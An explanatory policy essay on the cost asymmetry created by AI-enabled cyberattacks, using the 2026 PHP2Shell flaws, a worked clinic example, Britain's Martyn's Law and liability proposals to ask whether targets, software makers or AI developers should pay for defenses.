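# Who pays when cheap AI-enabled attacks force costly defenses onto every potential target

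## How a cheap attack makes many targets spend

Anyone who connects a computer to the internet has to protect it against people who may never attack it. The costs are very unequal because an attacker needs one method that works, while every organization open to that method needs a defense, including the many that will never be attacked. AI models have widened this gap by finding weaknesses in old software, writing code to exploit them and composing persuasive fraudulent messages for much less than skilled people charge for the same work.

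When attacks get cheaper, attackers save money, but any organization or person they might target has to spend more, whether or not an attack ever comes. Few of these targets helped make attacks cheaper, so people disagree about who should pay. Some would leave the cost with the targets. Others would charge AI developers (the companies that train and release general-purpose models), rely on those companies to help voluntarily, or use public money. In October 2026, two flaws in a common programming language led to emergency repairs across much of the web, which give a fair idea of what the spending consists of.

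### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language from the mid-1990s. It runs on web servers, where it gathers information and assembles the pages visitors see. According to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026), roughly 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known use PHP, including Wikipedia and WordPress blogs. The nonprofit PHP Foundation pays some of the developers who maintain the language.

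In 2024 the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, paid for the first outside security audit of PHP in years. The security firm Quarkslab spent two months on it and concentrated on the most critical parts of the code because money was limited, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). While repairing one of Quarkslab's findings, a developer under contract to the Foundation noticed signs of a deeper fault. PHP gives each page request a limited amount of memory. A request that hit the limit at the wrong moment could leave half-built internal data, which PHP would later treat as valid. The developers suspected that an attacker could exploit this, but nobody found a way.

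The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that the volunteers and contractors on PHP's security team then drafted several repairs. Each would have broken older programs, opened a new way to crash servers, or required changes to many add-ons that other people maintain. The team decided by consensus and could not agree. With no known attack to make the repair urgent, the work stalled and restarted over months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the decision process and a lack of resources.

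*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that lets open-source projects use cybersecurity models the company otherwise restricts. Under that programme, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP on July 30, 2026. On August 11, a Calif researcher reported that an outsider could use the same memory fault to run code of their choosing on a PHP server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, and the cloud security company Wiz reported further routes of attack on August 24. With one common server setup, the attack worked on default settings, before any of the website's own code had run. A related flaw in how PHP recovers from fatal errors could let one visitor's request use memory left over from another's. Security companies named the two flaws PHP2Shell.

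Wiz's researchers gave AI much of the credit. In a passage quoted in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026), they wrote that the necessary chain of steps was at the limit of what human researchers could practically manage, and that frontier models "substantially reduced that barrier". Wiz sells security services and was describing its own work, so its account deserves some skepticism, but the dates support it. People who knew about the memory fault had gone about two years without a working attack, while Calif had a working attack twelve days into its audit.

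For the next ten weeks, a small group kept the flaws secret while PHP's developers wrote the fixes. The plan was to get the fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026). On October 20, two days before the target date, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that PHP moved the release forward to October 21 and that a volunteer maintainer, Ondřej Surý, prepared the installable packages.

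PHP's maintainers told site owners to install the patch at once or shut down until they could, and many shut down. Agencies in the Netherlands and Finland took sites offline, as did the Internet Archive, according to Forlini's *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (2026). The security company Palo Alto Networks counted 22.6 million potentially vulnerable installations. ABC News' *What to know about the AI-detected security hole* (2026) also reported disruption to government services in the United Kingdom and Japan, and Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reported that Japanese banks went offline.

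The mass break-ins did not happen, at least in the first weeks. The web security company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, but as of October 22, German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed. The monitoring firm GreyNoise keeps vulnerable decoy servers online to see who attacks them. Its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists 209,276 attempts on those decoys by October 28 and two successes, both from one address. Most attempts probably failed because servers shuffle the layout of their memory and PHP exists in many versions, so an exploit tuned to one combination fails on others.

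Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported on October 28 that China-linked hackers had used the flaws in four countries, with 24 firewalls compromised and a network tied to the US government breached. Early attributions like this deserve some caution, since Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim that an attack on a European government agency had involved PHP2Shell, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. By November 19, Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) was calling the flaws "widely exploited", but it gave no figures, and the October measurements suggest that exploitation was limited.

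Losses may also arrive late. Hinton (2026), in *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*, found few insurance claims by November 4. The insurer Coalition expects claims to trail the break-ins by weeks, because victims don't file until the ransom note comes. Coalition sells cyber insurance, so it has no reason to play down the danger. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported that PHP fixed seven more critical vulnerabilities in November, one of which came from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell. Owners who had patched in October had to patch again four weeks later.

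### The shrinking time between disclosure and attack

Once a software patch is public, attackers can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw and build an exploit, while owners try to install the patch first. AI speeds up the attackers' work. The training company OffSec, which Hinton cites, says Wiz used AI to build in a week the kind of exploit that once took a top team months.

In the PHP case, the owners had no head start. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon logged the first attempts on October 17, four days before a patch was available. Whittaker infers that some skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. The Foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, said, however, that it had no evidence that hackers had successfully exploited the flaws before disclosure. Both accounts can be true if the early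 attempts failed.

*PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), by the security company CrowdSec, gives an almost hourly record of attacks on a PHP flaw. CrowdSec's filter blocked a first attack request at 10:37 UTC on October 21, more than three hours before PHP released its patch. The next morning, 405 new attacking addresses appeared within five hours, and 72% of them had attacked an earlier flaw, React2Shell, during the previous 90 days. Somebody had redirected an existing fleet of machines to the new flaw in a morning, at very little cost. Much of the activity was also ineffective, since half of the 1,187 addresses CrowdSec saw in five days sent a single request, though the known techniques need several.

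Owners take much longer to patch than attackers take to start attacking. Hinton reports that the median company rated by Moody's takes 87 days to fix half of its flaws that attackers are known to use, and only about a third of identifiable PHP installations run versions for which the October patches exist. Attackers needed only hours to start trying, so many owners will still be patching months after the first attempts. The difficulty of turning an attempt into a break-in saved them this time. One episode cannot establish how fast the interval is shrinking in general, but it does explain the shutdowns. An owner who cannot patch before the attacks begin can put a filter in front of the site or take the site offline, and taking it offline is expensive.

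### Who bore which cost

Nobody has published a total cost for the PHP emergency, but we can say who bore which costs and how each party might recover them.

| Who | What they carried | How they could recover it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Access to restricted models, research, two months of coordination | Reputation |
| Calif and Wiz | Finding routes of attack, measuring exposure, checking the patch | Publicity that helps to sell their services |
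| PHP Foundation and volunteers | Designing, testing and packaging the repair | Donations and grants; nothing for the volunteers |
| Hosting and firewall companies | Early patching, emergency filters | Customers' fees |
| Public agencies | Warnings, downtime on their own sites | Taxes |
| Site owners | Labor to test and install patches, business lost while offline | Prices, if customers accept them |
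| Insurers and break-in victims | Theft, ransom and clean-up; few known cases by early November | Premiums, or not at all |

Only the last row is loss. The rows above it are precaution costs, meaning the money, labor and downtime that people spend to avoid an attack. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) made the same point about the offline websites, which were down because their operators were being cautious and not necessarily because anyone had hacked them. Whittaker credits the secrecy before the release for the quiet that followed, but also says "We got lucky", since the flaws were so difficult to exploit. Either explanation would account for the quiet, so it is hard to tell from the quiet alone whether the caution was worthwhile.

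The Foundation, which had to produce the repair, was among the poorest parties in the table. Barron told Reuters that it had one full-time employee, herself, and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Board members are unpaid, and donations and grants fund the Foundation, according to the Reuters story, which The Express Tribune carried as *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). The Foundation spent less than $1 million in 2025, or under five cents for each of the 22.6 million installations that Palo Alto Networks counted. If owners spent even one dollar of labor per installation on patching, they spent more in a few days than twenty times what the Foundation spent that year.

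Grants had started to change this before October. Earlier in 2026, Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security, gave the PHP Foundation money to fund a full-time security engineer for six months, the Foundation announced. Two more people joined in July and September to handle security reports and strengthen the code. The Foundation says that without its funding, several people could not have worked on the memory fault full time and eventually around the clock.

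AI had also added to the team's routine work. The PHP Foundation counted 15 vulnerabilities that the team published between July 1 and mid-October, and over 100 reports that led nowhere because they were mistaken, repeated an earlier report or described something nobody could reproduce. Barron said that proposed code changes have nearly doubled in a year, but the number of contributors has not. A person can produce a plausible bug report in minutes with an AI model. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that somebody on the team must then read it and try to reproduce it before reaching a verdict. Most senders mean well, but attackers exploit the same imbalance in effort.

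### A worked example

All figures in this example are invented. Suppose a country has 10,000 medical clinics that use the same appointment software, and a criminal gang can attack them all at once. The attack succeeds at 5% of unprotected clinics, and each success costs the clinic $1 million. For $20,000 a year, a clinic can buy protection that cuts the attack's chance of success to 1%.

Suppose at first that exploits take rare skill, a campaign costs $500,000, and gangs manage only one every five years. An unprotected clinic then runs a 1% risk per year, which protection would lower to 0.2%. The expected saving is 0.8% of $1 million, or $8,000. Protection costs $20,000, so no clinic buys it.

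If AI cuts the price of a campaign to $5,000 and gangs run one every year, the yearly risk is 5% without protection and 1% with it. Protection now saves each clinic an expected $40,000 and still costs $20,000, so all 10,000 clinics buy it. The table gives yearly averages for these two situations and for two variations on the second.

| Situation | Attackers spend | Clinics spend on protection | Clinics lose to break-ins |
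|---|---|---|---|
| Costly campaigns, one every five years | $100,000 | $0 | $100 million |
| Cheap campaigns, one a year | $5,000 | $200 million | $100 million |
| Cheap campaigns, two a year | $10,000 | $200 million | $200 million |
| One cheap campaign a year, 20,000 clinics | $5,000 | $400 million | $200 million |

In the second row, the gang spends $5,000 and the clinics spend $200 million, which is 40,000 times as much. The cost asymmetry is this gap between what an attack costs the attacker and what protection costs all the targets together. The last column shows that break-ins cost $100 million a year both before and after the price of attacks fell. Somebody who counted only break-ins would conclude that AI had made no difference, even though the clinics were $200 million a year worse off.

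A second yearly campaign adds nothing to spending on protection, because the same product works against both. Another 10,000 clinics add $200 million, while the gang pays nothing extra because it can copy an exploit for free. If *N* targets each pay *c*, the total is *N* × *c*, however many attackers there are. The number of attackers matters earlier, when each clinic decides whether to buy protection. In this example, protection saves exactly the $20,000 it costs when there is one campaign every two years, so every clinic buys it above that rate and none does below it. Police who catch a few gangs, but not enough to push campaigns below that rate, therefore reduce break-ins without reducing what clinics spend on protection.

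The example is simplified. Real clinics differ in size and risk, a flood of attackers might make them buy stronger protection, and a gang might look for the clinics that have bought the least. The ratio of 40,000 to one does not measure waste, because the $200 million spent on protection prevents $400 million of loss. Without protection, the yearly campaign would break into 500 clinics and cost them $500 million. The spending is worthwhile, but nobody would have needed it if attacks had stayed expensive.

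The 10,000 clinics could also share one repair instead of each buying separate protection. Suppose the maker of the appointment software could remove the weakness for $2 million, and each clinic needed $500 of labor to install the repair. The total would be $7 million. The installation cost would still grow with the number of clinics. The PHP repair was similar, since a few developers wrote it once but millions of installations needed it.

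### Who gets the bill and who pays

A clinic that receives an invoice for $20,000 may pass the cost on to others. If it sees 8,000 patients a year and can raise its fees, the patients pay $2.50 each. If a public insurer sets the fees, the clinic has to take the money from wages, equipment or profit until the insurer raises its rates and taxpayers cover the cost. Economists call the question of who ultimately bears a cost its incidence. The cost tends to fall on whoever can least easily change what they buy or sell.

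AI developers would likewise pass on part of any charge through higher subscription prices, so clinics that use AI tools would pay some of the charge meant to relieve them. The share passed on depends on competition. A developer whose customers can switch to an untaxed open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run without its developer's supervision) cannot raise prices much, so its investors would bear more of the charge. PHP's volunteers charge nothing, so they cannot raise prices to make up for the weekends they gave up.

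Who is charged first still matters, even when the same people bear the cost in the end, because whoever is charged has a reason to reduce it. A software maker that has to pay for break-ins will look for weaknesses in its software, which a patient who pays $2.50 more per visit can do nothing about.

### Ways to assign a cost

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one whose action causes it. In the clinic example, an AI developer earns revenue from selling a model, while others pay the $200 million. Targets create externalities too. James Sullivan of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, told the Associated Press in the story ABC News carried that a hacker who controls a neglected server can use it to launch further attacks, so one owner's neglect endangers others. The PHP developers' work is a beneficial externality for millions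 of sites, but too little of it gets done because most of those sites contribute nothing. Governments and courts have several ways to shift such costs back toward the people who cause them, or toward people who can better afford them.

Liability makes somebody pay after harm has occurred. Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care, while strict liability applies even without one. Both fit cheap attacks poorly because many targets spend money without suffering an attack that they could sue over. A clinic that spent $20,000 on protection and had no break-in is in this position, and most of the cost of the PHP emergency was spending of this kind. Liability can still help such a clinic indirectly if a developer makes attacks rarer for fear of having to pay for other people's break-ins.

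A legal duty to take precautions applies before an attack. A government could require site owners to patch within a set number of days, or AI developers to screen their customers' requests for signs of hacking. Enforcing the duty doesn't require proof of who caused the harm. But the regulator has to know which precautions are worth their cost, and whoever has the duty pays for them, at least at first.

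A levy takes money from a group in advance and reserves it for a stated purpose. A hypothetical levy of ten cents a year on each of the 22.6 million exposed PHP installations would raise $2.26 million, more than double what the Foundation spent in 2025. It would be hard to collect, because people download the software for free and there is no payment to add it to.

A subsidy pays for precautions that someone else takes, usually out of taxes or donations, but it can leave part of the work unfunded. Public money paid for the 2024 audit of PHP, which led a developer to the memory fault, but PHP's security team then lacked the people to decide on a fix.

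One school of legal economics would choose among these tools by placing the cost on the least-cost avoider, the party that could prevent a given harm most cheaply. In the clinic example this is the software maker, who can end the problem for $2 million, plus some labor at the clinics. Otherwise the problem costs the clinics $300 million every year, $200 million in protection and $100 million in break-ins. For PHP it was probably the security team, which could have prevented the emergency by choosing any workable repair in 2024 or 2025. This is easier to see in hindsight, since nobody had demonstrated an attack at the time. The team also could not afford to pay. When the party best placed to act is poor, it makes sense for that party to do the work and for somebody else to fund it.

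Funding others creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. If a government promised to compensate websites for break-ins, owners who already take months to patch would have less reason to hurry. Private insurers face the same problem. Hinton reports that the insurer Chubb offers a policy clause that gives customers 45 days to patch a published flaw. The median company in Moody's figures would still have more than half of its exploited flaws open after 45 days. Paying for precautions creates less moral hazard than paying for losses, because recipients have to take the precaution to get the money.

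## The case for leaving the cost with the targets

If people take less care when someone else bears the loss, the simplest remedy is to leave the loss with them. It falls on them by default, so this needs no new tax or agency. Courts, insurers and, more recently, the British Parliament expect targets to protect themselves. The main difficulty is that many targets can't afford to, and some have stayed safe for years only because no attacker bothered with them.

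### What only the target knows

Only a network's owner can find out everything that runs on it, and even owners struggle to do so. Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, called software inventories "both really important and really hard" at a discussion covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation*.

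In March 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, announced a critical flaw. Staff at the American credit bureau Equifax patched the systems they knew about within days but missed one old web application, as Murphy and Stone recount in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). Attackers got in through it in May and copied records on about 148 million Americans, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended that the company automate its patching and keep a complete inventory, but it had done neither. The US government had warned Equifax about the flaw, but neither the government nor the makers of Struts could have known that the old application was still running.

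Owners also decide when to install an update, which backups to keep and whether a system can go offline for a day. Outsiders can't easily judge what those choices cost. In October 2026, a hobby site could shut down until its owner had patched PHP, while a shop that took all its orders online stood to lose a day's sales.

A target that pays for its own protection can also save money by reducing how much it needs. A clinic might stop taking bookings online, or delete old records, if that costs less than protecting them. If a government paid for the protection, the clinic would have little reason to consider either. The target also gets much of the benefit of the protection it buys. In the invented example of the 10,000 clinics, each clinic spends $20,000 a year to save itself $40,000.

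### What breached companies already pay

*Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, explains that in the United States the hacked company usually faces the legal claims. Surnow puts Equifax's short-term costs from its breach at $221.5 million, its legal settlements at $575 million to $700 million and its court-ordered security improvements at $1 billion or more. Several public authorities have also sued Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, for failing to protect consumers' data from a ransomware attack.

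Much of the cost of an attack is never litigated. According to Surnow, the casino operator Caesars paid hackers $15 million in 2023, and the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid $19 million in 2026. Targets that pay a ransom also face repairs, lost business and legal fees.

These sums are large enough to worry a board of directors, but small per person harmed. Even $700 million is less than $5 for each American whose records Equifax lost. Murphy and Stone add that consumers can sue for damages only in some states, and that a breach often leads to nothing more than bad press and a few dismissals. Breached companies therefore pay for their own disruption and repairs, but for only part of the harm to others.

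### How insurers encourage precautions

Insurance can make a target careful before anything goes wrong. In the clinic example, an unprotected clinic has a 5% chance each year of losing $1 million, so an insurer would need about $50,000 a year to cover it. A protected clinic has a 1% chance, so covering it would take about $10,000. An insurer that can check which clinics have protection could offer them a $40,000 discount on their premiums for using a product that costs $20,000. A manager who ignores a remote risk of disaster may still notice a discount of that size. Insurers also see hundreds of break-ins where a single clinic might see one, so they can learn more about which precautions work.

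Insurers enforce their conditions too. Attackers crippled the computer network of Hamilton, Canada, in early 2024. In 2025, the city disclosed that its insurer had refused to pay because some departments had not yet adopted two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Taxpayers had to cover about C$18 million. Chubb's 45-day patching clause also makes coverage depend on the policyholder's security practices.

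Insurance prices are a less reliable guide. Insurers were cutting cyber premiums in 2025 as they competed for customers, even though AI was making attacks cheaper. Premiums may rise again once claims do, but by then many customers will already have been breached. Insurance also has no effect on organizations that don't buy it.

### Britain's law for public venues

Britain's Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 takes this approach to a different kind of cheap attack. It is known as Martyn's Law, after Martyn Hett, who died in the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Many recent terrorists in Britain acted alone with a knife or a vehicle, which costs little and gives the police little to detect. In *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill* (2024), the official estimate of the law's costs and benefits, the Home Office said it was impossible to predict the threat at individual locations. It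 therefore chose to have all the larger venues prepare, an estimated 178,900 sites.

| | Standard tier | Enhanced tier |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Venues for 200 to 799 people; nearly all schools and places of worship above 200 | Venues for 800 or more, and large events with controlled entry |
| What they must do | Have procedures to warn, evacuate or shelter people | The same, plus a written assessment and practicable measures such as bag searches or cameras |
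| Official cost estimate per venue | £330 a year | £5,210 a year |
| Highest penalties | £10,000, plus £500 a day for ignoring an order | £18 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, plus £50,000 a day for ignoring an order |

The yearly figures come from ProtectUK's official guide, *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025* (2026), which describes the £330 as management and staff time, not cash. ProtectUK advises that a small venue's preparations could be as simple as locking doors, closing shutters and knowing a safe route to cover. The regulator will not charge for inspections. Its director for the law, Laura Gibb, wrote in *What Martyn's Law means for charities* (2026) that the duties will begin in spring 2027 at the earliest and can apply to volunteer-run village halls.

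Few venues would take these precautions for their own sake. The Home Office lists seven attacks since 2017 on venues that the law might cover, about one a year. If all 178,900 sites faced equal odds, a standard venue would gain from spending £330 a year only if the precautions would save it more than £59 million in an attack. The government had relied on venues to act voluntarily since the early 2000s, and businesses ranked terrorism well below fire safety and ordinary crime. Because the danger to any one venue is so small, even a government that wants targets to pay may have to order them to.

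The law's total cost is also high compared with the money it could save. The Home Office's central estimate is £1.83 billion over ten years, within a range of £0.6 billion to £4.9 billion. Venues would pay all but about £47 million of the central figure. The five attacks of 2017 had direct costs of £196 million, so the law would have to prevent more than nine times that much harm in a decade to pay for itself. Officials could not estimate how many attacks or deaths it would prevent. The only benefit they valued in money was a fall in ordinary crime, worth £20 million.

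The law also separates the duty to prepare from the duty to compensate. The regulator can fine a venue that has no plan, but the victims of an attack cannot sue the venue merely for breaking this law. Equifax was in nearly the opposite position, because its heavy costs came after the breach.

### The objections of small venues

The first draft of the law covered venues for 100 people or more, and people running the smallest ones objected. In 2023, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee found that the costs could force village halls, restaurants and small businesses to close, according to The Independent's *New security laws prompted by Manchester Arena bombing*. The committee also saw little evidence that the risk to smaller premises justified the measures. A senior Conservative MP told PoliticsHome that terrorists would not target village halls, and asked why any volunteer would accept responsibility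 if something went wrong.

In a government consultation in early 2024, 58% of respondents from venues for 100 to 299 people were at least somewhat worried that the cost would affect their ability to keep operating. The figure was 62% among village halls and community centres. Worried people are more likely to answer a consultation, so the true shares may be lower.

The government then raised the threshold to 200. Jeremy Leggett, who gave evidence about village halls, agreed that many of the concerns had fallen away, according to Parallel Parliament's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill (Second sitting)* (2024). Martyn Hett's mother, Figen Murray, who had campaigned for the law, was unhappy with the change. She told MPs that it would leave out about 100,000 premises, including every venue in her small town, according to Parallel Parliament's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill (First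 sitting) Debate*.

Some halls above the new threshold are also poor. The MP Luke Evans said that village halls in his constituency might struggle to make a couple of hundred pounds a year, and asked who would fund their training (Parallel Parliament's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill Debate* (2024)). At the Home Office's average labor cost for standard venues, £330 buys about 20 hours. Volunteers might cover those hours, but such a hall could not pay for them from its surplus. Businesses near the bottom of the enhanced tier may struggle more, because their costs are larger and they may be unable to pass them on to customers, as Neil Sharpley of the Federation of Small Businesses warned in TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses* (2024).

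Raising the threshold spared the venues least able to pay, but terrorists attack small venues too. Nick Aldworth, a former counter-terrorism official who wrote the proposal behind the law, told MPs that the victims he had met were caught up in attacks in little shops and restaurants (Home Affairs Committee's *Pre-legislative scrutiny of the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Draft Bill* (2023)). A government that makes targets pay must either burden the poorest or exempt them, and Britain mostly exempted them. Exempting them would be riskier online, because a hacker can try to break into every small clinic in the country in an afternoon, while a terrorist with a knife can attack only one small restaurant at a time.

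### When being overlooked stops working

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, is about organizations that neglect security. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations", in contrast to companies like Google that have large security teams and can adopt new defenses quickly. Their argument is the main objection to leaving the cost with the targets, because it suggests that many targets will not respond to the danger in time.

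Murphy and Stone argue that many organizations are easy to break into, but most have escaped serious harm because attackers had too little labor to go around. A person had to choose the victim, adapt the exploit, move through an unfamiliar network and work out which stolen files were valuable. Few people had the skills, many of those who did could earn a good living honestly, and the rest risked arrest. A small manufacturer with outdated software was therefore safe as long as richer victims were available, and each year without serious harm seemed to justify its low security budget.

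They expect AI to remove this protection in several ways. An attacker can hand most of the work to a model and pursue many victims at once, including those that would not be worth a skilled person's time. Untrained people can attempt attacks that used to be beyond them. Investigators will find it harder to identify culprits by their habits and favorite tools, so fear of arrest will deter fewer people. Models also turn the public description of a flaw into a working exploit much faster, which most hurts targets that are slow to patch.

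Murphy and Stone cite a 2025 British government survey that measured this neglect. It found that 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had two-factor login, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. There is also some direct evidence of how fast flaws can be exploited. One of the two authors used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from the flaws' public descriptions and the code's history.

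Murphy and Stone infer their explanation for the quiet years from the number of weak firms, the shortage of skilled criminals and the demanding job requirements that the Conti ransomware gang set for recruits. They have no count of neglected firms that attackers considered and passed over. They acknowledge that attackers might instead have held back to avoid provoking governments, but they reply that restraint gets harder to coordinate as attackers multiply, and that attackers often misjudge the damage they will do. The group blamed for the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said afterwards that it had not meant to cause shortages.

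The PHP attacks of October 2026 fit the prediction in one respect, because attackers made more than 200,000 attempts on GreyNoise's decoy servers even though these held nothing worth stealing. However, only two of those attempts succeeded, and criminals were scanning the whole internet for weak machines long before today's AI models. It is still unclear how many neglected firms AI has made worth robbing.

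Even if Murphy and Stone are right, supporters of the present arrangement can reply that a firm that spent little because attacks were unlikely has a reason to spend more once attacks become likely. The invented clinics did this when gangs began to run more than one campaign every two years. Murphy and Stone answer that firms will react too late, since most raise their budgets only after a break-in. If thousands of them then look for security staff in the same year, there won't be enough to hire. Money alone also doesn't fix old systems quickly. Equifax had been working on a modernization plan for two years before its breach and had still missed several of its main goals.

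I would give the delay more weight than the inference about attackers' motives, though neither author set out to rank this evidence.

The slow patching in Moody's figures supports the point about delay.

Murphy and Stone would keep the principle that targets pay. They want consumers to be able to sue any company that loses their data after failing to meet a legal minimum of security. They expect this to work mainly on large companies, which employ lawyers to manage the risk of lawsuits. They propose that governments subsidize or provide security audits for small organizations.

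### What small organizations can afford

Protection often costs a small organization nearly as much as a large one. Suppose a water utility needs $20,000 of monitoring a year. That comes to four cents per household if it serves 500,000 households, but $40 if it serves 500, and the small utility can't go offline while it raises the money. An analysis from CEPA, a Washington policy institute, cites recent attacks on water facilities in Michigan as evidence that smaller companies and public bodies already lack the resources for adequate security.

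In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to make water systems responsible for defending themselves by telling states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections. Several states and two water industry associations sued, partly over the cost to small systems, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October.

Many clinics are also unlikely to have money set aside for security. After the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, clinics that had not been hacked themselves went weeks without payment, and many needed emergency loans to survive.

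Small firms may also get the best defensive tools last. Surnow notes that Anthropic at first let only about 50 organizations use Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, and later about 200, most of them multinationals. Even with access, a small firm might not be able to afford the computing or someone who understands the results.

Leaving the cost with poor targets is less fair, and it also gives them less incentive to protect themselves, because a firm can't lose more than it owns. If one of the invented clinics has only $200,000 in assets, a $1 million break-in bankrupts it, and its creditors and patients bear the rest of the loss. Protection that lowers the yearly risk from 5% to 1% then saves the owners an expected $8,000 a year, instead of the $40,000 it would save if they bore the full loss. They won't spend $20,000 on it, even if they understand the danger.

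### The targets' claim on software makers

Targets can reasonably object to paying for flaws in products that other people sold them. The argument from knowledge and control supports them, because a buyer usually can't inspect or repair a supplier's code. By that argument, the supplier would be responsible for a flaw until a patch exists, and the owner would be responsible for any delay in installing it. Equifax would be responsible under this rule because it had a patch for Struts and missed a machine. The supplier would be responsible for the first attempts on the PHP flaws, which came four days before a patch was available.

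Buyers have little recourse under American law. Software licenses usually disclaim responsibility for losses, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial harm outside a contract. According to Surnow, no clear precedent exists for holding a supplier liable when the breached company took reasonable care. SolarWinds, which sells tools for managing networks, was not held liable for a 2020 attack that spread through its software. The Biden administration favored suing software providers but did not do so consistently. Surnow wants the government to settle whether makers of insecure software should be liable for it, as carmakers are for unsafe cars.

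The comparison with cars has limits, since nearly all large programs contain errors and a single error can expose millions of customers at once. Robert Knake, a former White House cybersecurity official, said in a discussion covered by the Harvard Gazette that liability for every harmful error "will kill off software development". He proposes a safe harbor that would make companies immune from liability if they had taken basic steps, such as using the latest secure version of any open-source component. This is close to a negligence rule with the standard of care written down in advance. Applying it would be cheaper than arguing over what was reasonable in each case, but the list of steps would need frequent updating.

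The European Union has chosen regulation through its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. Makers must design products securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Since September 11, 2026, they have had to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The other main duties apply from December 11, 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

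The fines go to governments, so the Act does not itself repay a clinic for a break-in. A separate EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain harms, including injury and the loss of personal data files. Only individuals can claim under it, so a hacked business still has to rely on its contract.

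Neither law would have made PHP's volunteers pay. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts free software that nobody sells and places only light duties, without fines, on foundations that support it. A company that builds PHP into a commercial product is responsible for checking it. But a site owner who downloads PHP for free has no seller to turn to.

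## The case for charging AI developers

A site owner who has no software seller to hold responsible can still look to the developer of the attacker's tools. If a criminal paid for a commercial AI model and used it to write the exploit, the developer earned money from the attack while the targets bore the cost. Supporters of charging developers want to shift that cost to them, mostly by letting victims sue. Lawsuits could make developers pay for break-ins, but targets would still pay for most of their own protection. A levy on developers could cover protection too, but a badly designed one would not make models safer.

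### What a developer leaves out of its accounts

Suppose the gang attacking the 10,000 hypothetical clinics relies on one developer's model, and that without the model the gang could still run only one campaign every five years. The clinics then spend $200 million a year on protection because of the model, while break-ins cost them $100 million a year with or without it.

Suppose also that the developer could have kept campaigns at the old rate by spending $30 million a year on a safeguard, such as checking customers' identities and screening their requests for signs of hacking. The safeguard would have saved the clinics $200 million a year. The developer would have received none of that saving, so a developer interested only in profit would have left the safeguard out.

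Another month of testing costs the developer a month of sales, but other people bear the cost of the attacks it might prevent. A developer that ignores those costs will also release models too early, including some that do more harm than good.

Developers have other reasons to be careful, since a notorious attack could drive away customers or bring new regulation. The externality argument therefore implies that developers will take some care but not enough, and it gives no estimate of the shortfall.

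Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, took this argument to court in September 2026, when it sued OpenAI and accused the company of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST alluded to a public letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders had told organizations to make cyber defense an immediate priority.

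### Gabriel Weil's argument for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants AI companies to pay for the harm they cause even when they have been careful. His paper *Your AI Breaks It?* starts with the limits of negligence. When a driver hits someone, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a large car. Weil expects courts to judge AI developers just as narrowly. If a developer carries out all the standard tests, and someone then gets around the model's safeguards and runs a huge internet scam, the developer probably owes nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

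American law already has a stricter rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can do great harm even when done carefully. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a tiger has to pay for the injuries that result, whatever precautions they took. Weil argues that courts can and should apply this rule to the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands.

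He prefers it to detailed regulation because developers know more about their models than regulators do. Researchers are still working out how to make AI safe, so a company could follow every accepted practice and still release a dangerous model. A company that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to use what it knows, and perhaps to hold a model back until better safeguards exist.

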